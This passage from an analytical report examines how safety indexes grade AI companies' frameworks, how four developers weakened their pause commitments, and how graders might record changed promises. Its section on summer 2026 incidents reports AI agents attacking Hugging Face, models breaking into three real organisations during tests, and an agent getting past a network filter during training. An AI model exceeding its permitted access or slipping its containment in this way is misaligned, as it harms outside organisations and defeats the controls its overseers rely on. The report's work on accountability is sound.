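### How four companies changed their pause commitments

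Companies can also change a promise before anyone tests it. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this wording and reports that Anthropic removed it from version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

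Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level of capability to keep risk acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new policy recommends ambitious safeguards for the whole industry and commits Anthropic itself to less. Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by comparing its models and safeguards with those of its competitors. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, must explicitly approve.

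Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The revised policy does require a risk report every three to six months. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity to defend the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It also concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic would pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

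One critic, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another, Zvi Mowshowitz, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments it found reasonable itself.

Both sides can be right, since a company may keep an exit clause in its policy while its staff assure people that the company won't use it. Graders should base their grades on the clause. Anthropic's May 2025 policy received SaferAI's highest score, and nine months later the company replaced it. A panel that had graded how hard each commitment was to withdraw might have given readers some warning.

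The other three companies also revised their frameworks. The table summarises the institute's evidence and its reviewers' comments.

| Company | Framework in the index | Change to the pause commitment | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.2, April 2026 | From a pause on its own to considering one in light of competitors | Regular risk reports and outside reviews |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | Requirements can change in response to competitors | OpenAI must announce the change, show that overall risk doesn't rise and stay more protective than others |
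| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Earlier commitments to pause effectively void | Covers manipulation, misaligned models and use inside the company |
| Meta | Version 2, April 2026 | Weaker than before | Covers loss of control |

Meta's revision shows that it can be hard to classify a new framework as stronger or weaker than the old one. In the earlier version, as METR quotes it, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. That threshold depended on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under the new version, a model can be critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to one, which seems easier to meet. Meta may therefore have lowered the threshold while also weakening its commitment about what it will do when a model reaches it.

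The argument for taking competitors into account is that pausing does little good if someone else releases an equally dangerous model anyway. This is a serious argument when a competitor is about to do so, but one reviewer for the institute objected that all the developers now excuse themselves from strict safeguards when others don't apply them. If each company may relax its safeguards because another has, one careless developer can lower the standard for everyone. Stelling and colleagues warn of the same effect.

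By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the institute, these offers depend on several well-resourced companies in different countries stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. None of the three committed to going first. Such a promise is hard to break because its condition may never be met.

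### Recording a promise that has changed

Suppose a company promises in January to pause if a model passes a certain danger test. In February it changes the promise to "we will consider pausing", and in March a model passes the test. The managers consider a pause and decide against it. The company has followed its revised framework, but it has also done what it promised in January not to do.

A grader who checks only the current framework will miss commitments that the company weakened during the year. If a company starts the year with ten commitments, keeps six and weakens the other four just before they would have constrained it, it has kept 100% of its commitments by the December text and 60% by the January text. Both figures belong in the report, because the first shows whether staff follow the rules in force and the second shows how far an outsider could have relied on the January commitments.

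Counting every withdrawn commitment as broken would be too harsh, because the company may have found that a test was measuring the wrong thing or replaced a poor safeguard with a better one. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate changes from weaker promises when companies publish no change log or justification. A grader can keep such a log for each commitment, with the old and new wording, the dates, the company's reason and what the company knew at the time. The grader should record withdrawing a commitment a year before it mattered differently from withdrawing it after a worrying test result.

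This work is getting harder because companies revise their frameworks so often. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five from February 2026 onwards. The Future of Life Institute graded version 3.2, although Anthropic had released version 3.3 in May, before the institute stopped collecting evidence. Graders should name the version they used and keep a copy, since readers may otherwise compare the grade with a different version.

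A company may also spread its promises over several documents. Anthropic, for example, has a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework's threshold for serious harm is close to California's, while the policy uses the term "catastrophic risk" only for much more extreme events. If Anthropic moved a commitment from one document to the other, a grader who read only one of them could mistake the move for a withdrawal or a new promise.

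### The incidents of summer 2026

The institute's reviewers saw no evidence from after 3 June 2026, so the incidents that companies disclosed between July and September offer a small test of the grades. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the incident that METR later investigated. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

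These incidents happened at the two companies with the highest grades, OpenAI and Anthropic, but they don't show that Mistral or DeepSeek is safer. If an open company has four incidents a year and discloses three, while a secretive one has ten and the public learns of two, the open company is safer but appears to have the worse record. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most transparent companies in the index. Both also test very capable models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, which gives them more opportunities for this kind of accident. Three disclosures are far too few to correct for these differences.

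The timing also complicates the test, because some of the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed dated back to April, when the institute was still collecting evidence. The reviewers couldn't have taken them into account, so they graded Anthropic on an incomplete record.

None of these incidents proves that a company broke its framework, and METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires a model with "High" capabilities to have strong safeguards before deployment and "appropriate security controls" during development. OpenAI must also sufficiently minimise the danger during development only if the model reaches the "Critical" level. Whether the attack on Hugging Face broke a commitment therefore depends on how OpenAI had rated the model and on what controls were appropriate. A critic could reasonably argue that the controls were not appropriate if agents could attack another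 company from inside a test.

Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks but applies mainly to models the company has released, so an accident in an internal test may fall outside it. If a model can break into a real organisation without its developer violating a commitment, the framework leaves out an important danger. Such an incident is better evidence of how effective the framework is than of how well the company follows it.

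The reviewers' comments were more useful than their grades in this case. OpenAI led the index in risk assessment, but the reviewers criticised the whole industry for paying too little attention to dangers that arise inside companies before release. They didn't predict the attack on Hugging Face exactly, because it happened during a test, but they were right to worry about the period before release.

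Companies can also do more than graders expect. In September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. A company with weakly worded commitments about pauses may still pause, but outsiders can't count on it.

A fairer test would use events that every company faces and anyone can see. When an index comes out, its organiser could list what each company has promised to do by a certain date, such as reviewing its framework or publishing a risk report. A year later, the organiser could compare each company's grade for adherence with the share of these promises it kept. This comparison wouldn't show whether the frameworks reduce risk, but companies could not improve their results by hiding accidents.

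### Does grading change what companies do?

People who grade companies usually hope to improve them. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They base this claim on earlier research and did not test it themselves. They also argue that comparing companies shows what is feasible, because a developer can't easily call a measure impractical once a competitor has adopted it.

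There is some evidence that the documents have improved. The institute reports that all five graded companies with frameworks have published and updated fuller versions, and Meta rose two places in the index after releasing a new framework in April 2026. However, legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching at the same time, so the companies may have been writing for regulators. If so, they would have made many of the same changes without grades.

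The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had whistleblowing records that were inconsistent with their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. Grading only the policy would have rewarded Meta without accounting for how it treated dissent.

Low grades may make companies less cooperative. In 2026, xAI did not answer the institute's questionnaire, for the first time since the first edition. Its previous grade was a D, but nobody outside xAI knows whether the grade influenced its decision not to respond.

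Grades can also work indirectly, by giving campaigners information they can use. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kogen of an index that rates technology companies on users' rights. Kogen read internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. This is evidence that people used the ratings, but it doesn't show that the companies changed.

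The pollution experiment in Gujarat is still the best reason to think that outside checks can change how companies behave, but most people who grade AI companies have neither the access those auditors had nor a regulator's backing.

An organiser could test the effect of grading by choosing 20 observable practices, publishing companies' grades on a random ten and privately recording their adoption of the other ten. If adoption rose over two years by 12 percentage points for the published practices and 9 for the private ones, laws and general progress would probably explain most of the improvement, and grading would account for about 3 points. The companies must not know which practices are on the private list. At least some of the 20 should require more than rewriting a policy, such as letting outsiders test a model before the company's staff start using it widely.
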